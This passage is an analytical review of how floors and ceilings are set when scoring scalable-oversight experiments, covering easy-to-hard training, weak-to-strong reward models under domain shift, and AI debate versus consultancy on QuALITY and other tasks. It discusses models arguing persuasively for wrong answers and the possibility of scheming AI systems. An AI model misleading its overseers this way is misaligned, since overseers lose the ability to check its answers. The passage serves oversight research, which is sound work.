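In most of the experiments so far, the training and test questions came from the same source. A real overseer may be able to label only easy or familiar questions and then have to rely on the model for hard or unfamiliar ones. An experiment on this problem has two possible ceilings, both measured on the same test questions from the test domain. The source ceiling is the accuracy of a strong model trained on correct labels from the training domain, and the target ceiling is the accuracy of one trained on correct labels from the test domain.

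The gap between a student and the source ceiling is the performance it lost because its labels were weak. The gap to the target ceiling is its whole shortfall, whatever the cause, compared with direct supervision in the new domain. A student can match the source ceiling and still do badly in the new domain, because even correct labels from the training domain may be of little use there.

### Training on easy questions

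If the training labels are all correct, the student is itself the source-ceiling model, and only the target ceiling gives an informative score. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used this design. Their score, supervision gap recovered (SGR), is

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" is the accuracy of a model trained on easy questions, "Hard" is the accuracy of a model trained on hard questions, and "Unsupervised" is the zero-shot baseline. The floor is this baseline rather than a weak supervisor's accuracy because, in the paper's experiments, an untrained strong model did much better than a trained weaker one.

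The questions came from ARC (school science), five science and mathematics subjects in MMLU, StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia that requires combining facts) and GSM8K. Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. On GSM8K, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones six to eleven. The main model was Llama-2-70b, with eight or ten solved examples in its prompt. The table gives the model's scores with 95% confidence intervals.

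| Dataset | Measure of difficulty | Hard test questions | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 1,588 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 1,588 | 0.98 ± 0.36 |
| ARC | Cognitive skill | 1,588 | 1.00 ± 0.20 |
| MMLU | High school or college | 603 | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 427 | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 333 | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that easy data usually recovers 70% to 100% of the gap. The estimates lie in that range, but only the ARC results for school grade and cognitive skill are precise enough to rule out values below 70%. They also call the results statistically significant, although the p-value is 0.08 for both MMLU and StrategyQA. A significant result here would only mean that the score is above zero, not above 70%.

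The SGR fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college questions, it was 74% with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with examples from third grade.

The zero-shot floor can make easy data look better than it is. Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems zero-shot and 56.2% after seeing eight examples of mixed difficulty. Any worked example shows the model how to lay out a solution, so much of the gain may be the same whether the examples are easy or hard. Suppose a model scores 5% zero-shot, 40% after examples that teach only the format, 52% after easy examples and 56% after hard ones. The SGR is 47/51 = 0.92 with the zero-shot score as the floor, but 12/16 = 0.75 with the format-only score as the floor.

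Hase and colleagues tested prompts with trivial questions in the right format, such as what colour the sky is on a sunny day. Accuracy still depended on how difficult the examples were, so format wasn't the whole explanation. But they ran this check on MMLU and StrategyQA, not on GSM8K, where the zero-shot score was so low. In the same check, when Llama-2-70b answered StrategyQA questions without writing out its reasoning, hard examples didn't help it at all. The ceiling was therefore no higher than the floor, which leaves no gap for the SGR to divide by.

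### Scarce and noisy hard labels

The ceiling models in these experiments had few hard examples to learn from. Even the fine-tuned ones had only 160, because MMLU had 603 college questions in the chosen subjects and Hase and colleagues needed most of them for the test.

Easy data probably works better when the training set is small. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits a bound on the model's error into two parts. The first part shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, and can be larger for hard examples because fitting them may require bigger changes to the model. The second comes from the mismatch between training and test data. It is large when the training data are too easy, and adding more examples of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

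Suppose that the zero-shot accuracy is 50% and the best possible accuracy is 70%. With n training examples, a model trained on hard data falls short of 70% by 100/√n points, while a model trained on easy data falls short by 40/√n points plus a fixed 6. With 160 examples, their accuracies are 62.1% and 60.8%, and the SGR is 0.90. With 16,000 examples, they are 69.2% and 63.7%, and the SGR is 0.71. The SGR falls even though the model trained on easy data improves, because the ceiling, which is the accuracy from training on hard data, rises more.

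Wrong labels in the hard training set also lower the ceiling. If the floor is 48% accuracy, training on easy data gives 56% and training on correctly labelled hard data gives 58%, the SGR is 0.8. If labelling errors reduce the hard-trained model's accuracy to 55%, the SGR rises to 8/7, or 1.14, with no change in the model trained on easy data.

Hase and colleagues studied which data is more practical to collect, assuming that hard questions cost twice as much to label or have twice the error rate. At equal cost, training on easy data gave better results on hard questions more often than not. With errors added to the MMLU labels, easy data was better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. These comparisons are sensible for someone with a fixed budget, but they don't show that easy data brings out everything the model knows. Showing that would require a ceiling from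 a model trained on plentiful, correct hard labels.

Training a ceiling model on too much data may teach it new skills. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, wanted their target ceiling to show what a model could already do. They used at most 650 examples because they found evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model new skills on some simple tasks. A ceiling model can also learn shortcuts. In their tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), certain prompts always went with certain answers, so they trained the ceiling on a version without those prompts.

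Hard data alone may not give the highest ceiling either. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models learned mathematics from a teacher model's feedback on their answers. Those trained only on very easy or only on very hard problems generally did worse than those trained on a mixture.

### Chess puzzles and the choice of test set

Burns and colleagues ran an easy-to-hard experiment on chess puzzles, with correct labels throughout. Each puzzle has an Elo rating, a measure of difficulty based on how often people of different strengths solve it. The researchers fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1300, usually with 50,000 puzzles, and counted those rated 2000 or more as hard.

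Across all test puzzles, the fine-tuned models beat the zero-shot baseline, even when they had trained only on puzzles rated 800 or less. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, but on the hardest puzzles the models did about as well as the baseline or slightly worse.

An invented example shows how much the test set and the floor matter. Suppose that 10% of the test puzzles are hard.

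| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary puzzles | Hard puzzles | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 50 | 20 | 47.0 |
| Trained on easy puzzles | 65 | 19 | 60.4 |
| Trained on puzzles of the tested kind | 70 | 35 | 66.5 |
| SGR | 0.75 | −0.07 | 0.69 |

The score of 0.69 comes entirely from ordinary puzzles. As in the main chess experiment, using a weak supervisor as the floor would hide the failure on hard puzzles. If the supervisor solved 5% of them, the score on hard puzzles would be 14/30 = 0.47. The zero-shot baseline on hard puzzles is the right comparison for an overseer who needs help with those puzzles.

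The low scores on hard puzzles may have a cause specific to chess. The models' pretraining data included only games by players rated 1800 or higher, so fine-tuning on beginners' puzzles may have moved the models away from stronger play they had already learned.

Burns and colleagues also tried this on language tasks, where they rated a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it. With all labels correct and the number of examples fixed, accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder questions into the training set. Large models still often did well after training only on easy questions. The results looked better when GPT-4 rated the difficulty instead, but Burns and colleagues warn that errors in the ratings could be the reason. Noisy ratings put some hard questions in the easy set, so the model trains on those too.

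### Difficulty for people and for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, make a similar criticism of Hase and colleagues. They estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models with a method from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. These estimates had little relation to most human measures, such as school grade or question length. "Easy" and "hard" sets based on human measures may therefore overlap a great deal from a model's point of view.

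Kordi and colleagues divided six datasets into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank with distance, and performance sometimes fell below the zero-shot baseline. They conclude that earlier work may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalization.

This is good evidence that training on easy questions may not help with hard ones, but it doesn't contradict a high SGR. Kordi and colleagues report gains over zero-shot accuracy rather than the share of a gap recovered. They left out the level each model was trained on, so they give no accuracy for training and testing on hard questions, which is the ceiling used to calculate SGR. If hard data helps no more than easy data, SGR can be high even when both gains are tiny. On ARC, gains were close to zero at almost every level. Their models had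 also already learned to follow instructions, unlike the base version of Llama-2-70b, so they had less to gain from learning the format. Human ratings can't explain all of the earlier result either, because Hase and colleagues also found high scores with a difficulty measure based on smaller models.

### Changes other than difficulty

Clymer and colleagues studied 69 changes of domain, from Python programming to US history, for example. Their models predicted which of two replies better follows an instruction. With S for a model's accuracy in the new domain, Z for the zero-shot baseline and T for the target ceiling, they define two scores:

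- elicitation = S / T
- differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

Dividing by T instead of the gap makes both scores harder to read. Elicitation looks too high because it gives credit for guessing. A model trained on Python reached 84% accuracy on history questions and an elicitation of 87%, which implies a ceiling of about 97%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model covered only 73% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling. Differential elicitation looks too low because even a perfect method scores below 100%. On the 15 hardest changes of domain, the best method averaged 12% and a method that always matched the ceiling would average about 48%, so the best method closed roughly a quarter of the gap.

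Many of those 15 tests separated following instructions from something that usually goes with it, such as sounding like ordinary internet text. On six of them, even the best method performed close to chance or worse. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reports a similar weakness in easy-to-hard methods, which did worse when the test material had a feature, such as a political slant, that was more prominent to the model than truth.

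The choice between ceilings sometimes makes almost no difference. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. The best type of probe recovered 75% of the gap to a ceiling set by training on correct labels in Alice's prompts. That ceiling was an area under the ROC curve of 0.867, and training on correct labels in Bob's prompts, the test domain, gave 0.862.

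A change of domain can also affect the supervisor alone. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on normal photographs and had it label distorted ones for the student. The student and the ceiling model both trained on distorted photographs, so the source and target ceilings were the same. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of distortion.

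### Separating the domain from the labels

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* trains both the supervisor and the student in one domain and tests them in another. It uses three datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Each reward model is trained on one dataset and tested on the other two in its category, which makes 24 transfers across two model families, Llama and Qwen.

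The study measures the gap from the student up to the target ceiling and splits it in two:

- total gap = target ceiling − student
- domain part = target ceiling − source ceiling
- weak-label part = source ceiling − student

The domain part is the loss that remains even with correct labels, and the weak-label part is the further loss from using a weak supervisor. The source ceiling cancels when the two parts are added, so they always sum to the total. The table gives the averages in percentage points.

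| Training method | Gap in the same domain | Gap in a new domain | Domain part | Weak-label part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weak-to-strong | 1.01 | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| Confidence loss | 1.56 | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |

ANCHOR is the study's own method, which penalizes the student when its internal activations drift far from those of the untrained model. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons for each choice and the weak model picks the final label. The domain part is the same in every row because it doesn't involve the student.

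With ANCHOR, about 96% of the average gap in a new domain would remain even if the supervisor's labels were perfect. The weak-label part averages only 0.23 points because gains and losses across the 24 transfers nearly cancel. It ranges from −5.2 to 4.8 points, and the student beat the source ceiling in 11 transfers. Ignoring the sign, it averages 1.4 points, so weak labels made more difference in individual transfers than the 0.23 average suggests.

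The domain part varies even more, averaging 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The next table shows how this affects the PGR of three students trained with ANCHOR.

| Training data, test data and model | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Source ceiling (%) | Target ceiling (%) | PGR, source ceiling (%) | PGR, target ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful, Llama | 52.96 | 61.15 | 60.98 | 72.64 | 102 | 42 |
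| HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful, Qwen | 59.43 | 56.82 | 58.40 | 71.31 | 253 | −22 |
| RAIL, PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen | 91.24 | 93.70 | 95.34 | 88.05 | 60 | −77 |

The Llama student scores 102% against the source ceiling but 42% against the ceiling set by a model trained directly on Anthropic Helpful. Both scores are correct. The weak labels did not measurably reduce the student's accuracy, since it beat the source ceiling by four of the 2,332 test pairs. Yet it picks the preferred reply only 61% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained directly. The 102% is useful for choosing a training method, while the 42% and, above all, the 61% are useful for deciding whether to use this model to judge replies.

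The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 did worse than its supervisor. Its PGR of 253%, computed with the source ceiling, is invalid because that ceiling is also below the supervisor. For this student, only the target ceiling gives a usable PGR.

The target ceiling was below the source ceiling in all four transfers to PKU-SafeRLHF. The Qwen model trained on correct labels from that dataset scored 88.05%, while the one trained on RAIL scored 95.34% on the same test, although RAIL has less than a third as many training examples. Without these four transfers, the average domain part would be 7.4 points instead of 5.22. Training directly on a dataset is evidently not always the best way to do well on it, perhaps because some of the training labels are unreliable.

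A target ceiling can also be too high, because the datasets differ in how they define a better reply. For instance, several people graded each pair of replies in HelpSteer3, while the UltraFeedback labels come from GPT-4's ratings. A model trained on the target data can learn its annotators' habits, but a student trained on another domain can't. The domain part therefore includes both a failure to generalize and disagreement between the datasets about which reply is better. To separate the two, researchers could have annotators relabel some Anthropic Helpful pairs under HelpSteer3's guidelines and measure how much of the 11.7-point difference between the Llama ceilings remains.

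## Debate experiments scored by judge accuracy

Most debate experiments have no student model and report how often the judge picks the correct one of two answers. A floor and a ceiling for that accuracy are easiest to measure when the debaters have read a text that the judge hasn't, and the best-known results come from such experiments.

### The hidden story

The questions usually come from QuALITY, the collection of long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. Researchers keep the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and each debater argues for one of them. The debaters can quote the story, and software checks each quote against the text so the judge knows which are genuine.

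The floor is the accuracy of either a naive judge, who sees only the question and the two answers, or a judge in consultancy, where researchers assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The ceiling can be the accuracy of the same judge with the full text, of expert readers or of the debaters, or it can be 100%.

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used versions of Claude 2 as debaters and judge. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. Reinforcement learning rewarded the debaters for convincing the judge, while the judge learned from the correct answers. On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy was 73.1% at the start of training, 74.7% halfway through and 77.7% at the end. A naive judge trained on the same questions as the debate judge scored 67.2%, 66.0% and 67.0%. The experiment had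 no consultancy condition and no judge that could read the full text.

The rise of 4.6 points has a standard error of about 2.7 points if the errors are independent, and it combines the effects of better debaters and a better judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) describes this rise as not significant and reports the first clear gain from such training, also on QuALITY.

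*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used 19 human participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, as both debaters and judges. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or took a small penalty to continue. The 413 sessions comprised 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human experts, and 87 debates and 76 consultancies with GPT-4 as the expert. The researchers added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the study, so the conditions differ somewhat in who took part and when.

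Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and compared human judges with model judges. For every turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and a second copy that could not see the story picked the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies had the same 900-word limit. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. To measure the human floor, the researchers collected another 480 judgements on 24 different questions. The model judges answered the 47 main-test questions and a larger set of 400.

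| Judge accuracy (%) | Naive judge | Consultancy | Debate | Judge or reader with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan, end of training | 67.0 | – | 77.7 | – |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 50 (chance) | 74 | 84 | 92.5 (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | 50 (chance) | 80 | 78 | 92.5 (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | 48 | 54 | 75.6 | 92.5 |
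| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60 | 78 | 88 | 89 (published) |

The arguments improved judge accuracy by 10.7 points in Radhakrishnan's experiment and by 27.6 points in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, although the final accuracies were similar, at 77.7% and 75.6%. The gains differ because the naive judge's accuracy was 67.0% in the first experiment and 48.0% in the second. With these accuracies as the floors and 100% as the ceiling, the normalized scores are 0.32 and 0.53.

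### How much of the gap debate closed

Of these three studies, only the one by Khan and colleagues reports a normalized score. In an appendix, they use performance gap recovered (PGR), a metric from weak-to-strong training, with the naive judge as the floor and the same model given the full story as the ceiling. Debate recovers about 60% of the gap. Michael and colleagues report only that human debate fell 8.5 points short of their estimated ceiling.

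The shares in the next table are calculated from the accuracies above. The papers report only the first, and their figure of 60% matches the calculation. "Text" refers to the last column of the previous table.

| Share of the gap closed by debate | Naive judge to text | Naive judge to 100% | Consultancy to text | Consultancy to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
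| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | 0.66 | 0.56 | −0.16 | −0.10 |

Debate beats both floors in the first three rows, and this holds for any ceiling above the floor. The claim that debate nearly closes the gap for human judges is much less secure. It holds with the published 89% as the ceiling, but debate closes less than half the gap when consultancy is the floor and 100% is the ceiling. It is also unclear whether people gain more from debate than GPT-4-Turbo does. People score higher in three columns, but slightly lower in the fourth because they already did well with a consultant.

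For the GPT-4 debaters, whether debate appears to help depends on the choice of floor. Judges who heard them debate did far better than chance, so the conversation was useful. But they did no better than judges who heard a single GPT-4 consultant, so the experiment gives no evidence that the opponent was useful. Readers could not learn this from the score of 0.66 alone.

The scores with consultancy as the floor are also less precise. For the human debates of Michael and colleagues, the standard error is about 0.07 with chance as the floor and about 0.19 with consultancy as the floor, even if we treat the ceiling as exact. Debate's 10-point lead over consultancy is only just significant (p = 0.04).

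Two of the three text ceilings are estimates. Pang and colleagues found that readers with unlimited time got 89% of QuALITY's hard questions right. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all such readers had answered correctly, so they expect people with the text to do better than 89% on their selection. Their results also suggest a ceiling above 89%. When they pooled up to six judgements per question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy after debate rose to between 95% and 98%, which would be a score of 1.2 to 1.3 against a ceiling of 89%. Michael and colleagues used a similar selection and asked their debaters after each session whether the official answer was correct. The debaters found enough ambiguous or wrong answers to suggest a ceiling of about 92.5%, though a reader may guess the official answer even when it is wrong. With a ceiling of 92.5%, the score of 0.97 for Khan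 and colleagues' human judges falls to 0.86.

The human floors are uncertain too. Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues started with a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so chance seemed a fair floor. But the 60% in the later study suggests that people who feel they are guessing can do better than chance. If 60% is the better floor for both studies, the normalized score for human debaters falls from 0.80 to 0.74.

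Accuracy also doesn't measure how sure the judge was. Michael and colleagues gave judges a score equal to the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had put on the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued. The natural floor is −1, which a judge gets by saying 50% and stopping at once, and the ceiling is 0, for a judge who is certain of the right answer at once. Human debate averaged −0.89, only 0.11 of the way from floor to ceiling, while accuracy on the same sessions was 0.68 of the way. Human consultancy averaged −1.24 and both GPT-4 conditions were also below −1, so these judges would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply, and judges who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right only 88% of the time.

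### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the benefit extends beyond story questions, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks involve an article hidden from the judge. Five involve no hidden information and cover general knowledge, advanced science, school mathematics, formal logic and common misconceptions. The last has college-level questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 served as debater and consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, the only judge that could read images.

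Every judge also answered directly, both without the article and, where there was one, with it. The paper charts the accuracies and describes the differences in the text, but reports no normalized score. Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task, but compared less favourably with the judge's direct answers without an article.

| Judge | Debate against direct answer, article hidden | Debate against direct answer, nothing hidden |
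|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, debate and direct answers did not differ significantly either (p = 0.11). On questions that came with an article, every judge was most accurate when reading it, so debate closed at most part of the gap between answering directly and reading the article.

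Without the direct-answer baseline, debate would have looked successful on every kind of task. Suppose a judge scores 70% alone, 60% after consultancy and 70% after debate, and the ceiling is 84%. Debate closes 0.42 of the gap between consultancy and the ceiling, but none of the gap between the judge's unaided score and the ceiling. The gap from the judge's unaided score matters more to an overseer, who can always answer without help. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline and say that strong evidence for debate would be a clear win over direct answers.

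They also give a reason not to dismiss debate. Developers tune chat models to answer questions but seldom to judge debates, so the direct-answer floor may benefit from training that the debate condition lacks. Training models to judge debates, as Radhakrishnan did, would test this.

These tasks also lack an obvious ceiling, because there is no article to give the judge. One candidate is the debater's own accuracy. Gemini Pro 1.5 correctly answered 84% of the questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions. But when Pro 1.5 is also the judge, its accuracy when answering directly is both the floor and the ceiling, so the gap between them is zero. A weaker judge has a lower floor, which leaves a gap, but the 84% is not a strict limit because a debate could expose mistakes that the debater makes on its own.

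### Missing text and missing ability

Hiding a text from the judge gives an unusually clean floor and ceiling. The naive judge and the judge with the text are the same model answering the same questions, so the gap between them, 44.5 points for GPT-4-Turbo, measures the effect of access to the story. Experimenters can't give a weak model a stronger model's reasoning ability in the same way. If they use the debater's accuracy as the ceiling instead, the gap includes questions on which the weak judge could not recognize the right answer even with the best argument for it.

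Hiding the text also makes the judge depend on the debaters, because any genuine quote gives the judge new information. When Khan and colleagues tested quotes and arguments separately, a GPT-4-Turbo judge did much better with quotes alone than with both together, and worst with arguments alone. Much of the gain in these experiments may therefore come from debaters finding the right passages and from software that guarantees the passages are real. That gain may not carry over to mathematics, where a weak judge can already read every line of a proof and quote-checking software can't certify that a step is valid.

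The same team had first tried debate without hiding any text from the judge. When GPT-4 was both the debaters and the judge, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten datasets. When Claude 2 judged GPT-4 debaters on MMLU questions, debate did no better than Claude answering on its own. The team switched to hidden stories partly because a judge who can see everything may ignore the debate and rely on what it knows. They also found that models weaker than GPT-4-Turbo were poor at weighing arguments, and hiding the story let them use the strongest available model as the judge.

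That is a sensible way to get an experiment working, and some real overseers will lack information as well as ability, for instance when an AI system has read far more documents than they can. But a score of 0.62 on hidden stories is weak evidence of how much of a gap in reasoning debate would close. Kenton and colleagues ran GPQA's difficult science questions once with nothing hidden and once with an expert's explanation of the answer as the hidden article. This could help connect results on information gaps to results on reasoning gaps, because the same questions test both. The second version is easier for the debaters, who no longer have to work out the answer.

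### What consultancy measures

Consultancy is a contested floor because its accuracy depends on how often the researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer. Let c be the judge's accuracy when the consultant argues for the right answer, w the accuracy when the consultant argues for the wrong one, and q the share of sessions with the right answer. Then

consultancy accuracy = q · c + (1 − q) · w

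The usual design sets q, the probability that the consultant argues for the right answer, to 0.5. A judge who always believes the consultant then scores 50%, no matter how much the consultant knows. In a debate, one debater always argues for the right answer.

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants with the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, so w is 60%. Given an overall accuracy of 74% and an even split, c must be about 88%. If consultants argued for the right answer 86% of the time instead of half the time (q = 0.86), consultancy would match debate's 84%. An honest consultant who has read the story should be right that often, since the estimated ceiling is 92.5%. The calculation assumes that c and w stay the same, which they might not. A judge who knew that consultants were usually honest would trust them more, and the remaining wrong answers would come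 from harder questions.

Researchers still have good reasons to use consultancy. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. If raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this training may reward a model for sounding right, and a consultant arguing for the wrong answer simulates that failure. Consultancy also controls for information. When the story is hidden from the judge, beating a naive judge is easy because any quote helps. A consultant can quote the story too, so the difference between debate and consultancy comes from the opponent. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts in which human judges made mistakes and found that in 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. An opponent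 would have had a strong reason to supply that evidence.

In the same study, more persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, and more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This supports debate as a method for stronger systems, but it also means that a more persuasive consultant lowers the floor. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, debate accuracy was 6 points higher with human experts than with GPT-4, and consultancy accuracy was 6 points lower. The score with consultancy as the floor therefore rose from −0.16 to 0.54, but half of the 12-point change in the gap between debate and consultancy came from lower consultancy accuracy.

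A stronger floor called double consultancy gives the judge one consultant for each answer, but the two don't respond to each other. Recchia and colleagues note that it was the strongest baseline in the study that introduced it. Radhakrishnan's debaters never saw each other's arguments, so that design was close to double consultancy. If double consultancy does as well as debate, the exchange adds nothing beyond the benefit of hearing both sides. Several results point that way. Kenton and colleagues found no significant loss when they cut debates from three rounds to one, and Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after one or two rounds.

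Letting the consultant choose an answer addresses the objection more directly. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that this can work even with AI systems that may be scheming, if developers train them to give the most convincing answers and justifications they can. Kenton and colleagues approximated this with their existing data by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. For open debate, they left the debates unchanged and marked the debater with the model's direct answer as the protagonist.

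An invented example shows how this affects the floor. Suppose the consultant chooses the right answer on 84% of questions, and the judge is right 90% of the time when the consultant argues for the right answer. When the consultant argues for a wrong answer, the judge is right 40% of the time if the researchers assigned it, but only 20% if the consultant chose it, because a capable model chooses wrongly mainly on hard questions. Judge accuracy is then 65% in assigned consultancy, where the assigned answer is right half the time, and 79% in open consultancy. If debate also reaches 79%, it closes 40% of the gap between assigned consultancy and 100%, but none of the gap between open consultancy and 100%.

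The real results were broadly similar. On tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate. On the other tasks, the two were about equal for the strongest judge, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. Debate had a large advantage only when the strong model had chosen the wrong answer. Judges caught the mistake much more often after debate than after open consultancy, where they mostly accepted it, but debate made them somewhat less accurate when the model was right. Cases where the model is wrong have little effect on overall accuracy because the model is usually right, yet they are the cases that need an overseer.

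In the online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' work, Roger replied that open consultancy is a way to extract what a model believes, not to catch its errors. On that view, the judge should trust a properly trained consultant. A judge who always did so in these experiments would have been right on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% with nothing hidden and 71% with images. Kenton and colleagues answered that they wanted to measure the feedback a consultant would receive in training, which depends on the judge's verdict. Trusting the consultant is therefore the right floor for someone who believes the AI is honest, while assigned consultancy is the right floor for someone who fears that it will argue for any answer it can get the judge to accept.

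*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses open consultancy as its main floor and still finds that debate helps, in a setting where nothing is hidden from the judge. One model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. Compared with open consultancy, adding the critic raised the judge's result by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points for three pairs of models and made no significant difference for two others. With a simpler prompt, one of the 14.0-point gains fell to 7.3 points.

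These are points of macro-F1, not accuracy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The paper also reports how often each model solves the problems alone. On the logic puzzles, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Those figures can't serve as ceiling and floor for the verdicts, because checking a solution is a different task from finding one. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference here either.

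*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (Sudhir et al., 2025) uses the agent score difference, which measures how much higher an AI scores when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. This measure doesn't require choosing a floor or ceiling.

### Judges measured against their own first answers

Two recent studies use the judge's accuracy before the debate as the floor. This suits questions on which people already have opinions, where 50% would be a poor estimate of their starting accuracy. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. Accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with consultancy. If the first figure is in percentage points, the final accuracy of 70.1% implies a floor of about 63%, and debate closed about 19% of the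 gap between that floor and 100%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people and language models on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The debaters were instances of Claude Opus 4.5, and no text was hidden from the judges. The table gives the debate results, with scores calculated against a ceiling of 100%. The language models in the table were not told what to believe.

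| Judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | Share of the distance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | −0.43 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | −0.90 |

Human judges gained five times as many accuracy points as Gemini 3 Flash, whose gain was not statistically significant, but they have the lower normalized score. Most of the model judges started close to the ceiling, so the gaps between their floors and ceilings are narrow.

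The human result has a different weakness. Carro and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each topic, and those who judged debates started below chance. If the debate had confused them into guessing, their accuracy would have risen to 50% and their score would have been 0.15, about half of the observed 0.28. The consultancy group started at 51.25% and ended at 48.75%, so guessing could not have raised its score. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. For groups of that size, the 8.9-point difference between the final accuracies has a standard error of about 7.6 points. The improvement within the debate group is significant (p = 0.028), but the evidence that debate left people better informed than consultancy is weak.

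Carro and colleagues also changed the floor deliberately, by instructing model judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. These instructions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy before debate from 91.8% to 50.3%. Debate then raised it to 60.1%, for a normalized score of 0.20, compared with −0.06 without the instructions. The score was higher even though the instructed judge was less accurate after debate than the same model had been with neither instructions nor debate.

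## Measures of debate that need no ceiling

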